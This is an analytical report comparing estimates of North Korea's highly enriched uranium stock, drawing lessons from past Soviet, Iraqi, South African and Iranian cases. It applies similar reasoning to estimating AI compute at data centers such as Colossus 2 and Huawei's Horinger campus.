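North Korea could not make everything needed for a centrifuge, so its purchases are a separate check on the number of machines. Government sources told Albright that from the early 2000s North Korea tried to buy enough goods for 10,000 centrifuges, mostly through private companies in China. Libya had ordered parts for the same number and planned to build a plant with 6,000. By analogy, the 2,000 centrifuges that Hecker saw at Yongbyon in 2010 looked like only part of North Korea's program.

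Albright thought the evidence on balance favored a second plant, but took the alternative seriously. North Korea might have spent the 2000s making components and then assembled its first large plant at Yongbyon, where 18 months would have been enough time to fit out the building. The estimate for the end of 2014 therefore had two versions:

- **Two plants.** A secret plant of 2,000 to 3,000 machines starts between the end of 2005 and 2010 and makes weapons-grade uranium, while Yongbyon makes only reactor fuel. The median is 240 kilograms, with a full range of 100 to 520.
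- **One plant.** Yongbyon makes reactor fuel for two years and weapons-grade uranium for the next three. The median is 100 kilograms, with a full range of 73 to 145.

If the halls Lewis and Lair describe had run since they were completed, they would have made about 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by the same date. That is nearly double the top of Albright's range, mostly because Kangson is larger and older in their account than the secret plant in Albright's. North Korea's purchases do not rule out the higher estimate, because the three halls that Lewis and Lair date to 2013 or earlier would hold 8,528 centrifuges, fewer than the 10,000 that North Korea was buying for.

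The halls completed since then are harder to explain from the known purchases. With VERTIC's count for the new plant, the national total is about 21,600 machines. Heinonen cites purchases between 2003 and 2008 that could have covered several thousand more machines, and others in 2010 and 2016, but reports no sign of further maraging steel for the rotors. North Korea must have bought steel unnoticed or learned to make its own rotor material. Heinonen warns that local materials may be weaker and so reduce output, so the usual figure of 4 SWU per machine may be too high for the newest halls.

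Rotor production is another limit. The Hecker-based scenario in Laderman assumes 1,500 rotors a year from two flow-forming machines, which shape metal into tubes. At that rate, making rotors for the 13,120 centrifuges in the halls completed since 2022 would take almost nine years, not counting replacements for worn-out ones. North Korea would have had to start stockpiling rotors by about 2017 or acquire more machine tools.

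Stanford's probabilistic model, which also starts from materials, gives about 175 kilograms of HEU a year according to Hecker, close to Lewis and Lair's 159 for the halls completed by 2013. The stock estimates differ much more because the two sides disagree about how many years the plants had been producing at about that rate. Hecker estimated 600 to 950 kilograms at the end of 2020, while the Lewis and Lair halls would have made about 1,950 by then.

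### Checking against the uranium supply

If the enrichment tails contained 0.3 percent uranium-235, producing the 2,860 kilograms of HEU in the simple calculation would have required about 620 tonnes of natural uranium. The seven fuel loads of the 5 MWe reactor would have required another 350 tonnes. VERTIC now puts national capacity at 375 kilograms of HEU a year, and at that rate the centrifuges alone would use 82 tonnes of natural uranium annually.

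A working paper from RECNA, a nuclear disarmament research center at Nagasaki University, quotes a report that one North Korean mining area holds 10 million tonnes of ore and can produce 19,000 tonnes of it a year. If the ore contained 0.1 percent uranium, a common grade for uranium mines, the deposit would hold enough for about 45 tonnes of HEU, but a year's mining would yield only 19 tonnes of uranium, enough for 87 kilograms of HEU. To support 375 kilograms a year by itself, the mine would need ore more than four times as rich.

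The amount of uranium in the ground is therefore unlikely to limit the stock, but the rate of mining and milling might. For now, that rate is a weak test of stock estimates, because the mine figures are secondhand and North Korea has other sources of ore. *Analysis of the DPRK's Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Kurbanbekov, Woo and Chirayath, 2019) used published literature to estimate both uranium reserves and HEU production under several scenarios. Its uranium estimates are a useful constraint, but its HEU estimates reflect the literature's disagreements about enrichment capacity.

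### The published estimates

The Institute for Science and International Security (2012) considered near zero a credible lower bound for the HEU produced through 2011. Later estimates rose quickly. *DPRK Nuclear Weapons Development Literature Review* (Laderman, Bergner and Fowler, 2024) collects those published from 2017 to mid-2024, including one from the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a government-funded institute in Seoul. The Asia Business Daily's *Possibility of Securing Fissile Materials Such as Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* (2024) reports another estimate, by Gregory Jones of RAND.

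| Date of estimate | Source | HEU (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | Albright | 100 or 240 (medians for one plant or two) |
| December 2017 | Hecker | 250–500 |
| End of 2020 | Hecker | 600–950 |
| End of 2022 | Albright | 1,425–2,185 |
| January 2023 | KIDA | 2,044 |
| 2023 | Sulgiye Park | 1,200 |
| End of 2023 | Jones | 1,000–1,900 |
| End of 2023 | VERTIC | 280–2,100 |
| April 2024 | International Panel on Fissile Materials | 280–1,500 |
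| End of 2025 | VERTIC | 1,800–2,600 |

New production explains only part of the rise in the low end of VERTIC's range, which went from 280 to 1,800 kilograms in two years. At 215 kilograms a year, the plants would have added 430 kilograms, bringing it to 710. The other 1,090 kilograms are HEU that VERTIC now thinks North Korea had already made by the end of 2023. The high end rose from 2,100 to 2,600 kilograms, close to the 2,530 that new production alone would give.

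*North Korean Fissile Material* (Christopher, Gregg and Grove, 2023) describes the model VERTIC had used to produce the earlier range. The model represents uncertain inputs as probability distributions and simulates the whole fuel cycle, based on known and inferred facilities. The low end depended heavily on which plants the model included. VERTIC ran three scenarios for Laderman, which gave 868 to 2,111 kilograms for the same date. One of them included only a pilot plant besides Yongbyon.

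After the photographs confirmed a large second plant, VERTIC dropped the 2023 scenarios with little or no enrichment outside Yongbyon, which left only one set. It also raised its estimate of the density of machines in the newer halls.

### Is the narrower range justified?

The top of VERTIC's 2023 range was seven and a half times the bottom, compared with less than one and a half times in the 2025 range. Removing the cases that assumed only one enrichment plant was justified, but several assumptions behind the remaining range have not been tested comparably.

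VERTIC assesses that North Korea "could have produced up to" 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes, so both ends of the range are upper limits on production. With VERTIC's apparent values of 4.2 SWU per machine and 242 SWU per kilogram, the simple calculation gives about 2,660 kilograms, near the top of VERTIC's range. Lowering that to 1,800 kilograms would require Kangson to have started more than 12 years later, or all the halls to have run only about two-thirds of the time.

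The assumed output per machine could change the stock estimate more than that. VERTIC assumed 3.7 to 4.7 SWU, or about 12 percent either side of the midpoint. If the rotors were made of the weaker steel, each machine would produce 1.8 SWU, and the same halls and dates would give a stock of roughly 770 to 1,110 kilograms. The machines' appearance and the customs records make this unlikely, but the photographs cannot rule it out.

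Ten years of output from a hidden plant the size of Yongbyon's first hall would raise the top of the range to close to three tonnes. The photographs are good evidence that North Korea has more than a tonne of HEU if its rotors perform as claimed, but they are much weaker evidence for choosing between 1.8 and 2.6 tonnes.

In June 2026 Grant Christopher of VERTIC put the stock at about 2,100 kilograms, according to Straight Arrow News. Readers cannot tell from that number alone how much it depends on the rotors and the start dates.

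### South Korea's two tonnes

South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, had already given a similar figure on 25 September 2025. He said that "intelligence agencies" put North Korea's stock at up to 2,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 90 percent, according to Arab News' *North Korea could have up to 2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium* (2025), which called this a rare public confirmation. SpaceWar calculated that this would be enough for about 47 bombs at 42 kilograms each, though it would be enough for 80 at Hecker's 25 kilograms.

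Other coverage the same day gave a different origin for the figure. The Sunday Guardian's *North Korea holds 2,000 kg highly enriched uranium* (2025), drawing on Al Jazeera, reported that Chung referred to civilian experts. According to *Kim Reasserts Nuclear Priority as Seoul Warns of 2,000 Kg HEU*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, officials then clarified that the figure came from civilian assessments, not new intelligence.

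None of these reports names the experts. KIDA's 2,044 kilograms is the closest published match, but it dates from January 2023. KIDA also assumed production of 170 kilograms a year, so its method would have given about 2,500 kilograms by the time Chung spoke. Chung's figure could also come from the top of VERTIC's 2023 range, 2,100 kilograms. The minister was probably repeating a civilian estimate, so the statement should not count as a government estimate that confirms the civilian ones.

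Other figures have spread in the same way. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives 1,425 to 2,185 kilograms for the end of 2022, exactly Albright's range. In 2024 the International Panel on Fissile Materials and SIPRI both gave 280 to 1,500, and Laderman and colleagues list the two as independent estimates. The panel's country page now gives 300 to 1,700. A month after SIPRI's figure appeared, a team that included both of its authors gave 1,000 to 1,800 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Laderman and colleagues explain that the two publications used different assumptions.

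Estimates with different numbers can still draw on the same analyses. The three VERTIC scenarios in Laderman come from Hecker's and Albright's analyses, so their results cannot confirm either analyst's. All three give 64 to 65 kilograms of plutonium because they vary little except in their enrichment plants, so their agreement is not strong evidence for that figure.

The Stanford model starts from materials and Lewis and Lair's method starts from floor space, but both rely largely on North Korea's claims for the performance of each centrifuge.

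## How accurate such estimates proved in other countries

Nobody can yet check the estimates of North Korea's stocks against its own records. In other countries, better evidence appeared later and revealed two kinds of error. Analysts misjudged the output of known plants (measurement error) or left out plants they had not found. The error band on an estimate usually covers only measurement error.

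### Soviet enrichment: reading a power grid from a photograph

In the 1950s the Soviet Union enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers again and again. The process takes about 50 times as much electricity per SWU as modern centrifuges, so CIA analysts tried to estimate a plant's output from its power supply. (Analysts now use power supply to estimate the capacity of data centers.)

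Censorship and travel restrictions hid most of the power network in the Urals, where the main atomic sites were. In July 1958, however, the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* published a photograph of the control room in Sverdlovsk that managed the network. Tape covered the names and meters on the wall board, but the layout of stations and lines was visible. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Henry Lowenhaupt of the CIA recounts how his colleague Charles Reeves, who had worked in a similar control room in Boston, deciphered it:

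1. Reeves recognized one hydroelectric station because its connections matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal.
2. He followed power lines whose construction the Soviet press had reported, and so identified the stations at their other ends.
3. He took certain dots on the board to be generators. At two stations, their number matched what a British delegation had seen in 1957.
4. A Soviet book gave the length of a line running "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of an enrichment plant.
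5. A photograph from a reconnaissance balloon showed that the line bypassed a nearby industrial city. The power station at its far end therefore served only atomic sites.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated the enrichment plant's power supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. Photographs taken by a U-2 spy plane three months later showed that the estimate was about 10 percent too high, which puts the supply at about 910 megawatts, within Reeves's range. Lowenhaupt does not explain the error. Cloud hid the plutonium complex at Kyshtym, so the flight could not test Reeves's estimate for that site, 150 megawatts plus or minus 30 percent.

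Even with an accurate power figure, the amount of uranium remained uncertain. If the plant ran on 1,000 megawatts and made only weapons-grade HEU, it would have produced about 18 tonnes a year at 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, about what American diffusion plants needed, but only 13 tonnes at 3,500. Analysts also had to guess how much of the plant's separative work went into less enriched uranium.

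The method later lost most of its value. Podvig (2011) writes in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* that the Soviet Union began introducing centrifuges in 1964 and completed the change from diffusion in the early 1990s. Modern centrifuges could do the work of a 1,000-megawatt diffusion plant with about 20 megawatts. An analyst who still assumed diffusion would have greatly underestimated a converted plant's output from its power use.

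A site's power supply is also weak evidence of what the site does. Reeves found that up to 100 megawatts went to an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. The U-2 photographs showed that the complex was a weapons factory and store, but according to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, it had also produced HEU until the late 1950s.

CIA economists subtracted ordinary power consumption from the region's total generation. The remainder could have gone to a hidden plant or to an ordinary factory they had missed. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* describes a search of satellite images for new industry that might explain the area's large power supply. Analysts found none, but they could search only cloud-free areas.

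### Soviet plutonium: measuring krypton in the air

Electricity is a poorer guide to plutonium production, because a production reactor uses it mainly to run pumps and other equipment. Analysts could have learned more from the reactor's heat, which Soviet planners took care to hide. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, warned that steam from cooling towers would reveal the first plutonium complex. He urged moving the complex to a lake, where it would not need towers, and Bukharin reports that this led to the choice of the site near Kyshtym.

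Some of the best information came from the Soviet Union itself. In September 1958 its delegates told a conference in Geneva that the country had started up an atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia". In *Somewhere in Siberia*, Lowenhaupt calls that announcement the key to understanding the Soviet plutonium plants.

American intelligence could also look for krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms in about 0.3 percent of fissions. Most of it stays in the fuel until a reprocessing plant cuts up and dissolves the rods. It then escapes into the air, where it reacts with almost nothing and decays with a half-life of 10.8 years. At the plutonium yield of 0.9 grams per megawatt-day used for Yongbyon, each kilogram of plutonium comes with a little over a gram of krypton-85. After correcting for decay, analysts can calculate:

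**plutonium separated = (krypton-85 in the atmosphere − krypton-85 from known plants) ÷ krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium**

Subtracting known releases from the total magnifies errors. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of krypton-85 and known plants released 60, with each figure uncertain by 5 units. The unexplained part is then 40 units but could be anywhere from 30 to 50, so a 5 percent uncertainty in the total becomes 25 percent in the result. Analysts also have to separate fuel reprocessed for weapons from fuel reprocessed for civilian use.

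The main advantage of krypton-85 is that analysts do not need to know where the plants are. Krypton-85 from a secret plant adds to the total unless the plant traps the gas, so the method can detect plants that analysts have missed.

Krypton-85 monitoring would be much less useful for North Korea. A full load of fuel from the 5 MWe reactor, with about 12 kilograms of plutonium, would release only about 14 grams of the gas. Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015) warn in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85* that the global background of gas from known reprocessing plants can hide secret releases. Analysts also need to know how much the local level normally varies to interpret a reading.

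### How the Soviet totals held up

The best later figures for the Soviet Union are still estimates. *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (2009) gives Russia's stocks in 2008 as about 145 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium and 950 tonnes of HEU, with an accuracy of no better than 30 percent. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* puts total plutonium production at 145 ± 8 tonnes, based on newly published documents and memoirs about how the reactors had run.

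The new evidence reduced the uncertainty from about 44 tonnes either way to 8, while the central figure stayed the same. This is encouraging but doesn't prove the earlier estimate was right, because one figure is a stock and the other is total production, and both depend on assumptions about the reactors' power. Russia has never published a full account that could be used to check the estimates.

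An error of 30 percent would be modest by North Korean standards, but for Soviet HEU it is 285 tonnes in either direction, enough for more than 11,000 weapons at Hecker's working figure of 25 kilograms per bomb. The error is less useful for judging how many weapons Russia had, since only about 350 of the 950 tonnes were in warheads.

### Iraq: an enrichment program nobody had counted

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, to check its foreign-supplied reactor fuel. They accounted for that fuel after the war. But Iraq had also been enriching uranium in secret, including in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha.

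Iraq enriched uranium mainly by electromagnetic separation. A machine called a calutron fires charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned them because they needed so much electricity and labor. Western intelligence agencies were watching for Iraqi purchases of centrifuge parts and did not expect anyone to revive the older method.

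Iraq built its first large calutron plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and was building a second at Ash Sharqat. Tarmiya stood inside a larger military zone and had no security fence of its own to draw attention. Even IAEA inspectors who walked through it in May 1991 could not tell what it had been for. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away huge magnets while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the program in July.

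The pre-war estimate for this route was effectively zero. Inspectors later found that it had produced a little over a kilogram of enriched uranium, well below weapons grade, so the error in the estimate of Iraq's stock was small. The error in the estimate of its capacity was far more serious, because Tarmiya was designed to produce about 15 kilograms of weapons-grade HEU a year, and the second plant was to be a copy of it.

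The United States had missed most of the program's sites. Its target list had two nuclear sites when the bombing began, according to a survey the US Air Force commissioned after the war. Inspectors eventually found more than 20.

Better measurement at Tuwaitha would not have helped. Tarmiya's electricity demand might have revealed it, as Verkh Neyvinsk's had, but the CIA already knew which places to examine in the Urals.

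### South Africa: checking a complete set of records

South Africa shows how much uncertainty remains even when a government cooperates. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA later that year. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built and then dismantled six nuclear bombs. The government let inspectors visit the sites they asked to see, interview staff and study the operating records of the pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, which had made the HEU.

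Inspectors could measure the HEU that South Africa handed over, but they also had to find out whether the plant had made more. They compared the uranium-235 in the natural uranium fed into the plant with the uranium-235 in its products and tails. If less came out than went in, some HEU might be missing.

The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. After further work on the records and the tails, the IAEA concluded that the balance was consistent with South Africa's declaration, given the usual uncertainties in such data. It found no sign that the country had hidden any material.

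A small gap in such a balance is hard to interpret because a plant makes much more waste than product. Producing a tonne of 90 percent HEU leaves about 217 tonnes of tails if they contain 0.3 percent uranium-235. If the true figure is 0.31 percent, the tails hold an extra 22 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in 24 kilograms of the HEU. That is about enough for one bomb by Hecker's figure, though South Africa's simple design used roughly 55 kilograms. The IAEA did not publish the declared total, so outsiders cannot express the remaining uncertainty in kilograms.

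The records also showed when the plant was idle, including a long shutdown after a chemical reaction in the process gas in August 1979. An outsider who assumed steady operation would have overestimated production, and the same might happen with estimates for North Korea's centrifuge halls.

### Iran: a measured stock that inspectors lost

Inspectors knew the size of Iran's stock of enriched uranium but lost track of it in June 2025. IAEA verification stopped on 13 June, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency could estimate the remaining 8 kilograms, less than 2 percent, from Iran's reports and the plants'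 past operating records.

No estimate for North Korea is nearly that accurate, but the figure is only for 13 June 2025. The agency's September 2026 report repeated it with the same date, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The stock could now be smaller if the bombing destroyed some of it, or larger if Iran further enriched the 184 kilograms it also had at 20 percent.

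Satellite images have not resolved the question. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes regular vehicle traffic in early 2026 at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency, whose standard is to check highly enriched uranium every month, asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not let it in.

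The agency's latest report, from 13 November 2026, showed little change. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site, and the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lacked "continuity of knowledge" of the HEU for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

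Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day. According to the November report, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they cannot tell how many centrifuges Iran might have available for the plant.

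Even a small plant would matter, because most of the enrichment work is already done. Turning 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium into about 276 kilograms of 90 percent HEU takes about 740 SWU by the separative work formula, if the tails contain 10 percent uranium-235. By Hecker's figure, that much HEU is enough for 11 bombs. Making the same amount from natural uranium would take about 53,000 SWU, more than all the halls on Lewis and Lair's 2025 list for North Korea could produce in a year.

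### Which error did more damage

Missed sites caused larger errors in the estimates than mistakes about known ones. Reeves was wrong by 10 percent about a plant the CIA had found, which was within the stated range. Analysts had not included Iraq's calutron plants at all, so no range accounted for them. Public estimates also omitted Kangson until 2018, and its main hall accounts for more than half of the HEU in the simple running total for North Korea.

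Measurement error is also easier to allow for than missed plants. Analysts can try several values for a reactor's power or a centrifuge's output and see how much the total changes, but they have no comparable way to choose a number for the plants they have missed. Krypton-85 measurements can help for plutonium because they cover a whole country, or even the whole atmosphere. Centrifuges release no similar gas in useful amounts, and records of a country's purchases are a much weaker substitute.

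Assuming too many hidden plants can be just as harmful as assuming too few. Having underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, American analysts became more willing to believe that Iraq was concealing nuclear work. In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, partly because most agencies thought that aluminum tubes it had tried to buy were for centrifuges. That judgment became part of the public case for the 2003 invasion. Investigators who searched the country afterward found no revived program and concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

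## Estimating a rival's computing power from its data centers

A rival's computing power can mean either its installed compute or its cumulative compute. Installed compute is the number of operations per second that the AI chips it has in place at a given time can perform. Cumulative compute is the total number of operations those chips have performed over a period. The installed chips resemble a reactor, and the operations resemble the plutonium it has made.

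Unlike plutonium, computing time cannot be stored. Plutonium that North Korea separated in 2003 could still go into a bomb today, but the hours when a chip sits idle are lost. The results of computation do last, since a company keeps the AI models it has trained. Ten thousand chips working for ten months perform as many operations as a hundred thousand working for one month, but the owner of the hundred thousand can do the next job ten times as fast. Installed compute is therefore the better guide to what a rival could do next, while cumulative compute is the better guide to what it could already have done.

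Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip that performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI.

### From cooling units to operations

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so analysts can work backward from the cooling equipment, much as Cochran did with the towers at Khushab. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out a detailed public version of the calculation. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the growth of AI, and its method has six steps if cumulative compute is included:

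1. Find the site. Leads come from news reports, company announcements and permits as well as satellite images. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.
2. Count the cooling units, and estimate how much heat each can remove from its type, its size and its fans.
3. Work out the IT power, meaning the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Analysts who start from a substation have the power of the whole facility, and must subtract what goes to cooling and other services. At peak, a facility needs about 1.2 times its IT power if a large cloud company runs it, and about 1.4 times otherwise.
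4. Divide by the power per chip, including the chip's share of the server and network. This is typically about 1.74 times the power of the chip alone.
5. Multiply by the speed of the chip.
6. For cumulative compute, multiply by the operating time and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve.

In short:

**installed compute = IT power ÷ power per chip × speed per chip**

**cumulative compute = installed compute × time × share of peak speed achieved**

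Each step has a counterpart in the plutonium estimate:

| Step | Data center | 5 MWe reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the site | Many candidate buildings, with new ones going up | One known reactor |
| Measuring the heat | Cooling units are usually in view, and their size gives a maximum | The heat goes into a river, where analysts cannot measure it |
| Dating the operation | Moving fans and water vapor | Warm discharge, melted ice and steam |
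| Average output | Depends on how full the racks are and how hard the chips work | Analysts assume 70 to 80 percent of full power |
| Output per unit of energy | Depends on the chip | About 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day |

Analysts are better off with a data center when they measure heat, and worse off when they convert it into output.

### A worked example

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good example because the company later disclosed what was inside. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from 8 September 2025, enough to support about 200 megawatts. An analyst with only that image could take this figure as IT power.

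Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time, which gives a range of 143 to 280 megawatts. The racks might be anywhere from 76 percent full, a rate reported for a Chinese data center district, to completely full. The chips might be H100s, which use about 1.5 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers and network, or newer B200s, which use about 2.2 kilowatts but are 2.5 times as fast. To illustrate the range of a year's cumulative compute, the low case assumes ten months of operation at 20 percent of peak speed, and the high case assumes twelve months at 40 percent. Chips fall short of their peak speed largely because they wait for data from memory and from one another.

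| Result after each step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chillers | 121 | 121 | 1 |
| IT power the chillers can support | 143 MW | 280 MW | 2.0 |
| IT power of the equipment installed | 109 MW | 280 MW | 2.6 |
| Chips | 72,000 | 128,000 | 1.8 |
| Installed compute | 72,000 H100e | 320,000 H100e | 4.4 |
| Cumulative compute in a year | 7.5 × 10²⁶ operations | 8.0 × 10²⁷ operations | 11 |

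The range for the number of chips is narrower than the range for power because the high case uses chips that need more electricity. The range widens again once the calculation includes chip speed. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so a proper error band would be narrower than the table's extremes.

According to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, the first group of chips at the site consists of about 110,000 GB200 processors (Nvidia's rack version of the B200) using 210 megawatts. Adding Epoch AI's usual 14 percent for other computing equipment brings the IT power to 239 megawatts. The chips amount to 278,000 H100e, well inside the range. An analyst who had guessed the right chip and used the central figure of 200 megawatts would have estimated about 92,000 chips, 17 percent too few.

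SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, did better. In 2025 it estimated the cooling capacity at about 200 megawatts, enough to run roughly 110,000 GB200s, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. SpaceX later disclosed the same number of GB200s, but the estimate may not have been blind, because Elon Musk had posted about the site.

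### How accurate the cooling method has been

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of several hundred products. These suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operators run it. In practice, errors have been smaller. For seven cooling towers at Google's data center in Omaha, the model estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, while the water flow given in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. For sites where Epoch AI had a less direct reference, such as a disclosed number of chips, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the reference value.

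That second result is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the reference data. The model's larger errors before the adjustment may better indicate how accurate it would be at an unfamiliar kind of site.

Epoch AI made one such error at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, where it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The mistake is similar to that of the misidentified reactor vessel at Khushab. Epoch AI caught it because 1.5 gigawatts was far too much for a building of that size, but an error of 50 percent would have been harder to notice.

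Analysts can often check a cooling estimate against other evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI used six sources, including the substations, gas turbines, cooling equipment and company statements. Estimates from these sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. An American site has public permits for its diesel generators and turbines, but a rival government may publish nothing comparable.

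Power equipment can mislead too. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, reports that the electricity for Colossus 2 comes from a separate site in Southaven, Mississippi. An analyst who looked only for a power plant or grid substation beside the building would have missed most of the supply.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the older Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. It also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation is cautious about precise figures and agrees that images cannot show the chips, but it defends using them to estimate capacity roughly and to check what companies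 announce.

Colossus 2 shows that such checks can refute an announcement even with a wide error band. In January 2026 Musk announced that the site had reached one gigawatt, but satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI estimated the site's operating IT power at 239 megawatts in January, 490 in April and 946 in June.

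The Federation also suggests photographing a data hall before its roof goes on, when markings on the foundations may show where the racks will stand. Heinonen did much the same for Yongbyon's second centrifuge hall.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, and its campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the campus's installed compute from satellite images, public documents and chip sales.

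The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left the North zone out of their estimate because its buildings have few cooling towers and so probably hold no powerful AI chips. Four apparently complete buildings in the West and South zones have dense cooling equipment, and their combined IT capacity was estimated at 286 megawatts using the cooling model.

The next question was whether the buildings were running. One image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. A moving fan is stronger evidence than a finished roof, but it does not show how many chips are working below. Three buildings had shown signs of operation by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the following timeline:

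| Building | Operating by | IT power of the site (MW) | Installed compute of the site (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 87 | 41,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 170 | 81,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 (estimate) | 216 | 104,000 |
| 6 | February 2028 (estimate) | 351 | 141,000 |

The table lists the first four buildings at 216 megawatts instead of 286 because Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. Building 5 adds nearly twice as much power as Building 1 or Building 4, though it looks much the same. An analyst who estimated the compute from floor area, as Lewis and Lair did for centrifuges, would have missed this difference.

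Images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between a chip's sale and its first use. They estimated that the three operating buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C appears to be about 0.76 times as fast as an H100. The estimated total is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they calculated that the site would have used about 11 percent of the 910Cs sold, which they found plausible.

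Colossus 2 has about 1,112,000 H100e, so Horinger has roughly 7 percent as much. If the figure for Colossus 2 is exact, the confidence interval for Horinger puts the share between 3 and 13 percent. The 7 percent is therefore imprecise, but Colossus 2 is far larger at either end of that range.

The gap in electrical power is much smaller than the gap in compute. Horinger has 170 megawatts, 18 percent of Colossus 2's 946. The chips account for the rest of the difference, since each megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much compute. If Huawei had filled its three buildings with Nvidia's B200s, the site would have about 200,000 H100e and look the same from above.

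The comparison covers two sites rather than the whole of both countries. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centers, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, could match or slightly exceed Horinger.

### A conversion factor that keeps changing

Physics fixes the 5 MWe reactor's plutonium yield closely enough for an analyst to use the same figure for a reactor of this type anywhere. Compute per megawatt depends on engineering that improves every year, as figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and its two other site pages show:

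| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | Installed compute (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | Google's own | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha, 2028 (projected) | Google's own | 395 | 904,000 | 2,290 |

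Google's site would have four and a half times as much compute by 2028, while its power would rise by only two-thirds. An analyst who estimated power from the cooling equipment and kept using the 2026 ratio of compute to power would miss most of the increase. But newer chips do not always give more compute per megawatt. In Epoch AI's projection for Horinger, the sixth building adds 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, a lower ratio than in the existing buildings.

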